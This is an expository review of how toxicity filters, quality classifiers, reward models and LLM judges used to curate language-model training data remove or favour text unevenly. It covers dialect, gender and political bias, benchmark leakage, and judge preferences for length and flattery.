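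Liu and colleagues made an exception for AnswerCarefully, a set of 1,462 safety examples. They kept the original answers and had gpt-oss-120b add only the reasoning. The counts after filtering also add up to 1,462, so the set had no net loss. They therefore protected the data with the most explicit norms from both rewriting and removal, but not the Japanese norms that appear in ordinary questions about work or family.

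The team also removed other questions about the model itself, again using gpt-oss-120b to find them. They added two small replacement sets covering the model's identity, its development and safety-related topics. One has 249 questions and answers, which people wrote in Japanese and the team translated into English. The other has 240 examples about facts such as the model's name and cutoff date. The team wanted to stop the model from describing itself as somebody else's product. But a filter for all questions about the model would also remove "Do you mind being switched off?", so most of what the model learns at this stage about how to discuss itself comes from a few hundred examples.

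The Olmo rule against mentioning other developers could have a similar side effect. Applied literally, it would remove both "I am ChatGPT" and "Should the government regulate OpenAI?" The second is a contested policy question, and a model company has a stake in the answer.

Here is how the published SFT filters compare:

| Model or tool | Stated value judgments | How the filter detects them | Removal counts |
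| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 | No Chinese political values; no unsafe chat | No method given for political values; metadata tags for unsafe chat | By dataset and step, but not for political values |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | No nationalism or political alignment; safe responses | Keyword patterns, with examples; a content-safety classifier | None |
| Step 3.5 Flash | No "harmful content" | Unspecified rules | None |
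| LLM-jp-4 | None in the quality filter | gpt-oss-120b grades five general criteria | Sizes before and after, by dataset |
| CuratorKIT | No toxic text | Detoxify scores, with default cutoffs | Depends on the user's data |

The Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Nano reports contain the most explicit value judgments in this group, partly because their developers were more candid. A developer who writes only "we removed low-quality data" may have made the same choices without disclosing them. Counting the value judgments in technical reports would therefore penalize the most open developers.

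### The examples that nobody can see

Even a detailed report describes the filtering rule but not the text it removed. An outsider could recover some of the text removed from the Olmo data by comparing WildChat with the final SFT dataset, since both are public. The comparison would show which requests are missing, and the released scripts would help explain why. The missing responses are harder to recover because DeepSeek R1 wrote them for this project. Unless the team also published its unfiltered data, nobody else can read the reasoning chains the team rejected for their political values. Generating new ones with R1 would give a similar sample but not the same text.

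The data released for Nemotron 3 Nano is even less informative about its filter. NVIDIA published most of the model's training data, and if the filter worked, a search for "our values" should find few or no matches. That result would confirm that NVIDIA applied the rule, but it wouldn't show whether the deleted examples were propaganda or parenting advice.

Publishing the deleted text wouldn't show how removing it affected the model. Even if every example NVIDIA removed was nationalist, the trained model might still have learned such views from other data, or it might not have learned them even without the filter, because the examples were too rare to matter. To find out, a developer has to train the model with and without the filter and ask both versions the same political questions. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found that targeted filtering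 of Olmo's SFT data often had very little effect on the behavior in question, which gives some reason to doubt that the difference would be large.

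## Tests of toxicity filters: whose text is removed

Outsiders usually can't read the text a developer's filter deleted, but they can run the same filter on text whose dialect or subjects they know and count what it removes. Researchers have done this for many toxicity filters, mostly using web pages and social media posts, so the results apply to instruction data only to the extent that they reflect the filters rather than the kind of text tested.

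### The word list behind C4

Google researchers made C4, a pretraining corpus, from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They dropped every page containing any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was first used to keep such words out of a search engine's autocompletions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list and found that the list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%.

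When 100,000 of the removed pages were sorted into 50 clusters by vocabulary, only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics.

The test for dialect used a model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, which estimates how closely a text resembles the English of different groups in the US census. The list removed 42% of the pages closest to African American English and 32% of the Hispanic-aligned pages, compared with 6.2% of the White-aligned pages. By the selection formula, these removals multiplied the odds of African American to White-aligned English by 0.58/0.938, or about 0.62.

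Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to match the list than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sample was text the list was meant to remove, but the false positives included pages about same-sex marriage and dating.

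The dialect figures should be treated with some caution. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American Language (their term for the dialect) to read C4 texts that the same dialect model had selected. The readers found features of the dialect in just 23% of the texts the model was most confident about. Many of the others were strings of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The 42% figure therefore partly reflects the removal of pages about hip-hop, whoever wrote them.

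The bias still appears with a better measure. Deas and colleagues also ran a detector for 17 grammatical constructions, such as the habitual "be" in "He be driving", and the word list made all of them rarer in the texts they had extracted. They also found some support for the list, since texts that readers considered stereotyping or inappropriate for a model to write were more common in the unfiltered version. This evidence is weak because the readers hardly agreed with one another on these two judgments.

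### How classifiers learn a bias against a dialect

Classifiers trained on labeled examples can pick up a similar bias from the people who labeled them. According to *Not Safe for All* (2026), Maarten Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 that moderation systems systematically flagged African American English as offensive. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work as evidence that hate speech classifiers reproduce their annotators' stereotypes.

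If annotators who don't speak a dialect mark many friendly posts containing "ain't" as rude, the classifier learns to count "ain't" as evidence of rudeness, whatever the rest of the post says. *Not Safe for All* reports that Xu and colleagues, in a 2021 study of detoxified language models, linked the penalty on minority dialects to spurious correlations of this kind.

Reward models have a related weakness. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that they match human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American Language.

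In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) single out the developers of Dolma, the Allen Institute's pretraining corpus, for assessing their toxicity classifier on several English dialects. Deas and colleagues later tested 16 filters on web text. Thirteen of them, including the Dolma classifier, were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English.

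But their test compared average scores, and a gap in averages doesn't show how many texts cross the threshold for removal. If very few texts in either dialect come near the threshold, even a biased classifier will remove about the same share of each.

### Seven filters and the people they remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier counted removals directly by identifying the people named in the removed text. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from an August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. Software found the personal names and matched them to Wikipedia pages, then to a database of 10.8 million people that included each person's gender, origin and occupation. The samples contained an average of 128,025 matched mentions each.

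They sorted people into four groups, by gender and by whether they were Western or post-colonial. The second distinction depends mainly on country of birth, but the post-colonial groups also include members of some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. Men made up 79% of the mentions, and Western men alone made up 67%.

Five of the seven filters target harmful text. They are the C4 word list, a list of slurs from a database called HateBase, Google's Perspective API, Dolma's toxicity classifier, and profanity-check, a classifier that the developers of a corpus called the Pile had used. The remaining two are quality filters, which keep documents that resemble either Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed:

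| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase slur list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
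| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Each of the five toxicity filters removed mentions of a group of women at the highest rate, but the gap between women and men varied a lot. Dolma's classifier removed mentions of Western women three times as often as mentions of Western men, and profanity-check about four times as often. For Perspective, the difference is fewer than five mentions per sample, too small to conclude much from. Origin had no consistent effect. The C4 list removed fewer mentions of post-colonial people than of Western people of the same gender, while the HateBase list removed more.

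The occupations of the people named explain much of the gender gap. For men, the occupations that the toxicity filters removed most often were roughly the most common ones in the samples. For Western women, the occupation removed most often was pornographic actor, which was not among their five most common overall. For post-colonial women, "model" was among the five occupations removed most often but not among the five most common overall.

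Much of the gap therefore seems to come from sexual vocabulary in text about particular women. A developer who doesn't want pornography in the training set would call many of these removals correct, and Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that the effect isn't necessarily negative. But a word list would also remove a sentence about a performer's lawsuit over unsafe working conditions if the sentence named her profession.

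The two quality filters, which removed more text about men, measure resemblance to reference texts, not toxicity. A hateful sentence can read much like an encyclopedia, so a classifier trained to recognize Wikipedia may keep it. That filter kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of those that the toxicity filters had flagged. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Since both filters kept flagged sentences at a higher rate than sentences overall, the removal of text about men is not a side effect of removing harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier don't identify its cause. Sports results and similar listings may contribute if they name mostly men and read unlike the reference texts, but that is a guess.

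These rates also show that some filters change the overall mix very little. Women account for 21.5% of mentions before filtering, 21.2% after the C4 word list, and 24.7% after the OpenWebText filter. A developer who ran both would probably end up with a larger share of text about women than at the start, even though the toxicity filter was biased against them.

The choice of toxicity filter also determines which text is removed. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and Dolma's classifier 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged 90% of the sentences Perspective flagged, but only 36% of those Dolma's classifier flagged. The most frequent matches on the HateBase list included "slave" and "blacks", along with the harmless phrases "married to" and "of white".

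The benchmark covers people famous enough to have an entry in the database, and it uses text written about women rather than by them. Its results are therefore little evidence of how a filter would treat an unknown woman's request for advice.

### Safety classifiers in current use

Developers have trained language models such as Llama Guard and WildGuard to judge whether a request or a response is safe. Companies mostly use these classifiers to screen live conversations, but developers can also run them over training data, as NVIDIA did with its safety responses.

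Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues tested three guardrails, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and a research model called MD-Judge, alongside four older pretraining filters. They used sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned a gender identity or a region of origin. All three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people:

| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
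| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |

These percentages are high because the researchers calculated them only on sentences that at least one of the four older filters had already flagged, so they are not the rates for ordinary text. This selection could also distort the comparison between groups. If the sexual word list selected most of the sentences about transgender people, and other filters selected most of those about cisgender people, a guardrail that flags sexual content would flag the sentences about transgender people more often, even if gender identity had no effect on its output.

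Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions. But 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans also contained a word from the C4 word list, which is made up mainly of sexual terms. Llama Guard may have flagged the sentences because of those words rather than the region. A test on unselected sentences would separate the two explanations.

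The team also had two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decide which to remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept describes the characters in a film, including a drag queen who resembles the activist Sylvia Rivera. The figures probably overstate the usual error rate, because the researchers chose many sentences that the systems classified differently. Still, a guardrail that is wrong about most hard cases would be unreliable for screening requests about sex, gender or abuse.

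In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used a smaller but more carefully labeled set of 300 social media posts. Each post contains one of three slurs that the targeted group sometimes uses with pride or affection. At least five members of the relevant community judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The researchers tested Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's moderation model, plus four general-purpose models. None reliably agreed with the community's judgment, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed.

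Llama Guard's policy defines hateful content as text that demeans or dehumanizes people, so by that standard a reclaimed slur should pass. Adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed how models justified their decisions more than it changed the decisions. This suggests that developers can't fix the problem just by writing a better policy. The test was somewhat unfair to WildGuard, which was built for chatbot conversations, not social media posts, and whose yes-or-no outputs don't show which kind of harm it found.

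Similar errors can affect people who argue against abuse. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, cites earlier evidence that Perspective over-moderates LGBTQIA+ communities and counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hateful posts. In an instruction set, a filter with this fault could remove a request for help answering a racist relative, because the user would have to quote the relative's words.

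### Filtering conversations before fine-tuning

In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) tested toxicity filters on fine-tuning data. They built a set of 40,000 conversational exchanges, 30% of them offensive, and trained three chatbots on it. The largest, Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat, gave toxic responses to 8.8% of toxic prompts after training on only harmless exchanges, and to 50.8% after training on the mixed set.

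Filtering the mixed set first with Perspective reduced this figure to 29.0%, and OpenAI's moderation service reduced it to 38.0%. A classifier that the team built from LLaMA-2-Chat did about as well as Perspective, at 28.2%. The filters reduced harm, but the examples they missed still taught the model a good deal of toxic behavior.

The team then replaced the flagged responses instead of deleting the exchanges. The rate fell to 0.9% when they used their own classifier and a polite stock reply. Unlike a deletion, a replacement shows the model how to answer a toxic prompt. But the stock reply was generic, so the model may have become less toxic by becoming evasive.

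The filters also missed some kinds of harm more often than others. In a second dataset, the team used three kinds of harmful response: agreement with a toxic statement, biased opinions, and replies that ignore signs of distress, such as hints of self-harm. Perspective caught 84% of the first kind, 51% of the biased opinions and only 20% of the replies that ignored distress, which are harder to detect because they often contain no abusive words. If a dataset contained equal numbers of each, filtering would reduce the total amount of harmful material but raise the share that ignores distress from a third to about 55%. The remaining material would therefore disproportionately teach the model to overlook a user in trouble.

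A 30% share of toxic examples is much higher than a developer would expect from a modern teacher model, and the harmless exchanges came from conversations between people. The experiment is therefore a better guide to chatbots trained on scraped or donated conversations than to those trained on fully synthetic data.

### Models trained with and without toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested how toxicity filtering and other changes to pretraining data affect a model in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on versions of C4 and the Pile that differed in age, sources and filtering. For the toxicity experiments, they removed documents that scored above various thresholds on Perspective.

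Stricter filtering of pretraining data produced models that wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognizing it, even after the researchers fine-tuned every model on the recognition task. The strictest filter, which removed 39% of C4, also lowered average scores on question-answering tasks by 2.7%. The mildest, which removed 2%, raised them slightly.

Some of the drop in scores under strict filtering may come from having less data, but removing text doesn't always hurt. A quality filter that removed 9% of C4 raised the same scores by 2.5%. Quality filtering also made the models' output more toxic, which fits Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding that toxic text passes such filters easily. The models recognized toxicity best when the *least* toxic documents had been removed.

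Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output with Perspective, the same tool they had used as a filter. A model that learned to avoid a dialect that Perspective scores too harshly would also appear less toxic. Their results therefore support the claim that filtering reduces what Perspective detects. This covers much of what most people mean by toxicity, but it also includes some of the errors described above.

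In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether later training changes the trade-off. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a small model from the Allen Institute, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic and again scored the output with Perspective, from 0 to 100.

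| Model | Toxicity with no 4chan text | Toxicity with 10% 4chan text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After pretraining | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| After SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| After DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| With weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

These scores are for prompts from the ToxiGen dataset. Steering means shifting the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes the toxicity easier to suppress without disturbing other abilities. In support, they found that simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activations of the model trained with 4chan text.

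Under steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training data was 4chan text, and it rose again at higher proportions. Stronger steering reduced toxicity further but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. These models had one billion parameters and were trained on at most 26 billion tokens. Current assistants are far larger, so the best proportion for them could be quite different.

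The SFT result is the most useful for judging whether a filter's effects reach the finished assistant. The two pretrained models differed by eight points, but after SFT on ordinary instruction data, the one with 4chan text was slightly less toxic. On a second set of prompts, a gap of 15 points also disappeared. In these small models, the instruction stage outweighed a large difference in the amount of toxic text in pretraining. Longpre and colleagues' models, by contrast, remained worse at recognizing toxicity after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may change a model's habits more easily than it adds an ability that pretraining failed to build.

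## Tests of quality scorers: which answers count as good

"Quality" is harder to define than toxicity, so a developer who filters for it depends on whatever the scorer has learned to reward. Developers mostly use small trained classifiers to select web pages for pretraining, and reward models or LLM judges to select responses for instruction data.

### How a quality classifier is built

The developer starts with a small collection of text it considers good, called the reference set, and a large sample of ordinary web pages. Software converts each document into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier learns from these to tell the two collections apart. The classifier gives every web page a score between 0 and 1, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring fraction.

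Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, worked out what this score measures. For a perfectly accurate classifier, it is

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of document x in the reference set and on the web. Suppose that recipes make up 10% of the reference set and 5% of the web, while worked physics problems make up 2% and 0.1%. A typical recipe then scores 0.67 and a typical physics problem 0.95, although the reference set contains five times as many recipes. A page scores well by being unlike the rest of the web as well as by resembling the reference set.

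Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on pages selected in this way, using several reference sets, including OpenOrca, a collection of instruction data with GPT-written answers. Stricter selection generally raised the models' scores on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. But when OpenOrca was the reference set, the model trained on the most strictly selected pages predicted OpenOrca's text worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages. The classifier was therefore not selecting close copies of the reference text. The researchers conclude that the gains come mainly from dropping bad pages.

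They also built a reference-like collection large enough to train on directly, and used it as the reference set for a second round of filtering. A model trained on the collection answered 50.1% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly, and a model trained on the refiltered pages answered 53.8%. But the better model was trained on only the top 1% of pages, so this comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effect of removing the worst text from the effect of picking the best.

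The scores also tracked features that have little to do with quality. With OpenOrca as the reference set, shorter documents scored higher, because OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical web pages. The classifier had no such bias when the reference set was KnowledgePile. Nait Saada and colleagues then tested whether the score measures quality more generally. If it does, training on high-scoring text should also help a model predict low-scoring text. Training on the better text mostly did help when they lowered quality artificially by shuffling the words in some documents, but not when they ranked documents with the classifier, which suggests that its score is closer to a measure of style or subject.

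### Encyclopedic style and exam questions

Some classifiers learn from a language model's grades instead of a reference set. For the widely used FineWeb-Edu classifier, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters graded web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller model learned to reproduce the grades. Developers commonly keep pages that score at least 3.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this classifier and two similar ones from NVIDIA. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia articles, with instructions to change the presentation but not the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the NVIDIA scores rose by slightly more. Depending on the classifier, roughly 5% to 7% of pages went from failing to passing. In a separate test of the FineWeb-Edu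 classifier, average scores rose in all 26 subject areas.

Some of the increase may be deserved, since a rewrite can make a messy page clearer and easier to learn from. To check the original grades, three students rated each of 100 pages using the same instructions as the Llama model. Their scores were 0.77 points lower on average. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller. Still, the gap suggests that the classifier learned some of its leniency from the model that graded its training data.

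A preference for encyclopedic prose could affect which perspectives a model is trained on, even though it isn't a preference for any political position. A mother's account of living with her son's addiction would probably score lower than an encyclopedia entry on addiction, even if a model could learn more from the account about how to treat him.

Resemblance to exam questions can also raise a page's score. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) hid 35 questions and their answers, taken from three benchmarks, among 99,965 web documents and had four quality classifiers rank the whole collection. The DCLM classifier, trained partly on instruction data, put every question from two of the benchmarks, MMLU (academic subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), in the top 5%. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also ranked the questions highly. The team's own classifier, trained to recognize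 accurate, clear and well-written text, did not noticeably favor them.

In general, the classifiers known for producing better-performing models ranked the questions higher. Keeping only the top 5% of pages by DCLM score makes a benchmark question that has leaked onto the web about 20 times as common in the training data. Godey and colleagues found exact matches for 24% of MMLU questions in the training data of OLMo 2, for which the Allen Institute used the DCLM classifier, and for only 1% in the data of the first OLMo. These figures are rough, partly because a question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" can match by coincidence.

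This complicates the usual evidence that a quality classifier works, which is that models trained on its selections score higher on benchmarks. The Gaperon models had disappointing benchmark scores, but an LLM judge tended to rate their early versions above comparable models for writing quality. The team acknowledges that other choices, such as how it packed documents together for training, may have lowered the scores. The experiment with 35 questions shows what the classifiers rank highly but doesn't measure how much of any model's score comes from leaked questions.

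Different classifiers also select quite different parts of the web. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers on one snapshot of Common Crawl. Only 368 websites were among the top 1,000 contributors to both selections. Developers usually choose between classifiers on practical grounds. *Beam Model Technical Report* compares classifiers by how well they agree with quality labels and how efficiently models learn from the pages they rate highly. Its in-house classifier beat DCLM's on both measures, with a 1.35-fold gain in computing efficiency. Neither measure would show a change in the viewpoints represented in the selected pages.

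### Length, lists and flattery

Superficial features often affect which responses reward models and LLM judges rank higher, even though these scorers receive the request along with the response and so can in principle recognize a good answer in any style.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, they had a language model write two answers to each of 100 requests, with one answer exaggerating the feature and changing as little else as possible. Four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) then chose between the answers. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority view was the standard.

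Across all features, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. Disagreement was above 50% for both vagueness and jargon, and lowest for lists, at about 15%. The models favored lists in 89.5% of pairs, a strong preference that people mostly shared.

The sycophancy result is the most relevant to values. The requests expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The LLM judges picked the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people and the reward models picked it about half of the time. A developer who used one of these judges to choose between such pairs would therefore select mostly sycophantic answers. The effect may differ in size in current pipelines, because GPT-4o wrote the test answers with deliberately exaggerated flattery and developers now have newer judges.

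Some of these preferences may come from the human choices that the reward models learned from. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. A model can turn a moderate tendency into a much stronger rule. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which the exaggerated answer was marked as worse, the models' disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

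Some developers correct for length directly. When Yu and colleagues built preference pairs with a reward model, they added a length penalty to its score, so that the shorter response won when two scores were close. They did this because a scorer that rates long answers higher can make a model's responses grow longer during training. Length is easy to correct for because a program can count it, but flattery is much harder.

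### Confidence and the judge's own style

Judges can also penalize an answer for admitting uncertainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that adds expressions of confidence or doubt to answers without changing whether they are correct. Most of the judges were biased against these expressions, especially those that signal doubt. Larger models were less affected, so today's strongest judges may be less biased.

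A judge can penalize expressed uncertainty and also prefer vague answers, because a vague answer avoids specifics without expressing doubt. An uncertain answer can be specific and identify what might be wrong. A judge with both biases would favor confident generalities. It could also shift the mix against whichever stance is hedged more often, like the faulty refusal detector described earlier.

Many judges also favor their own answers, although this bias is difficult to measure. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests. The differences ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models rated their own answers lower than other judges did. A model that rates its own answers highly may be right, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores with reference judgments of the same answers.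 It names text style and the judge's post-training data as two factors in self-preference.

When questions have known answers, researchers can check more directly whether a model that prefers its own answers is biased or judging well. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models preferred their own answers more often, but that these answers were usually better. Models still sometimes preferred their own wrong answers, but this harmful self-preference decreased when they reasoned at length before deciding.

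Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suspected that some of the remaining bias was ordinary incompetence, since a judge that can't solve a problem may vote for a wrong answer whichever model wrote it. They compared a judge's votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's answers in similar cases. Only 51% of the examples from earlier studies remained statistically significant, but these accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. So the earlier studies counted too many cases, but most of the effect they measured seems to be real.

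None of these corrections works well on contested questions. If a judge model prefers an answer about euthanasia from its own developer's model, no answer key can show whether that answer is better argued or just fits the judge's assumptions. Human ratings can help, but people disagree about such answers partly because they have different values.

### Requests in another dialect

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They used automatic rules to translate the requests and answers into African American Language, then checked how often each reward model still scored the preferred answer higher. All 17 became less accurate, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

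Some errors changed the kind of help the reward model favored. When the user asked in White Mainstream English where to have a sick dog euthanized, one reward model favored a sympathetic answer that suggested talking to a vet. In the translated version, it favored a refusal. Another reward model correctly favored a refusal in the original version of a conversation, but in the translated version it favored an answer that revealed a partner's phone PIN. In a selection step, errors like these would give the two groups of speakers different demonstrations of when an assistant helps or declines.

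The evidence for a general bias against the dialect is weaker. All 17 models gave lower scores to answers translated into the dialect, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But the translation rules can produce unnatural text, and a reward model might penalize the awkwardness instead of the dialect. On 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models scored White Mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no clear difference. This test is also flawed because the texts were mostly social media posts with no request attached, which reward models aren't trained to score.

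When a request was in African American Language, all 17 models scored an answer in White Mainstream English above the same answer translated into African American Language. This preference is less clearly harmful than the loss of accuracy. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The preference also matters less for instruction data than the errors in choosing between answers, because teacher models mostly write standard English.

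### Political lean in reward models

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) compared reward scores for opposing political statements. GPT-3.5 wrote 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic and kept as similar as possible in style and length. Three publicly available reward models, all trained on ordinary human preference data, scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

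To try to keep subjective preferences out of the training data, the team then trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets of facts about science, well-known entities and everyday life, removed the little political content they found, and trained models of three sizes on each dataset. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher on average than right-leaning ones, and the gap usually grew with model size.

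A possible explanation is that false statements and right-leaning statements share some wording, such as more frequent negation. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a much simpler model that could use only short sequences of words. Of the four datasets, it reproduced the political pattern only on the one that language models had generated. Shared wording therefore doesn't explain most of the result, and the team did not identify the cause.

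Left-leaning statements scored higher on climate, energy and labor unions, but right-leaning ones scored higher on taxes. Some of the difference may reflect accuracy, since a statement that denies climate change is likely to be less accurate than its counterpart. GPT-3.5 may also have written more persuasive statements for one side, and matching their length wouldn't correct for this. These reward models score opposing political statements differently, but the experiment can't show how much of the gap is unjustified.

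A developer who selects for truthfulness, without meaning to favor any political view, could still change the mix of political views in the data, although average scores don't show by how much.

### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model usually starts out as an ordinary language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that it keeps some of the original model's preferences. They studied ten leading reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma.

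The researchers used questions that call for a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and recorded the reward model's score for every entry in its vocabulary as the answer, so the results didn't depend on which answers a model generated. They used 54 versions of the prompt, half of which asked about the worst thing instead of the best. They then compared the rankings of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "capability", with the rankings of words they associate with communion, such as "love" and "friends".

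Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. For the question about the greatest thing, the ten answers that Gemma-based models scored highest included an average of five communion words and no agency words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. In earlier work, some of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

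The same difference appeared in the underlying language models before and after their instruction training. To test whether preference data removes it, Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training, then stabilized. With about 100,000 preference pairs, the difference between their Llama-based and Gemma-based models became small. But reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that much training, and another team's pair still had a large gap after more than 630,000 preferences. That team used a training method designed to preserve more of the original model, which may explain why the gap lasted.

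One-word answers poorly represent the advice and explanations in instruction data. Christian and colleagues cite earlier tests that searched for high-scoring answers of several words and found similar patterns. But a longer answer's score also depends on its accuracy, tone and detail, which could outweigh a small preference for one value over another.

Suppose a user asks whether to turn down a job abroad to stay near an aging parent, and a teacher model writes one answer that stresses the user's ambitions and another that stresses family ties. If the one-word preferences carry over to full answers, a Llama-based scorer would be more likely than a Gemma-based one to keep the answer that stresses ambitions. The developer might have chosen between the scorers for their speed, license or benchmark accuracy, without considering how they would rank such answers.

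### Whether the scorer changes the trained model

Most research on selecting instruction data is about whether selection makes a model more capable or helpful. According to Yu and colleagues, researchers once thought that training depended largely on the amount of data, but later found that smaller, carefully selected sets often work better.

In an influential early test, *AlpaGasus* (2023) used ChatGPT to grade the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset and trained a model on the roughly 9,000 with the highest grades. GPT-4 rated this model's responses above those of a model trained on the full dataset. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) then showed that training on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses worked at least as well, without a quality scorer. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) tested several selection methods on much larger datasets and found that most barely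 improved on random selection.

These results leave it unclear how much a quality score adds. Long responses may teach a model more, but the first two studies compared models using LLM judges, which tend to favor long answers. Selecting long examples can therefore improve a model's results without making it more useful. Random selection doesn't favor any stance on average, so if it performs nearly as well as a scorer, a developer has less reason to accept the scorer's biases.

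A more recent experiment varied the filter and the teacher separately. In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, as teachers to generate questions and answers from 1,500 passages of contracts, biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. Each teacher produced about 8,000 candidates. The researchers damaged about 20% of the examples, for instance by making them contradict the source, so that they would know which ones a filter should catch.

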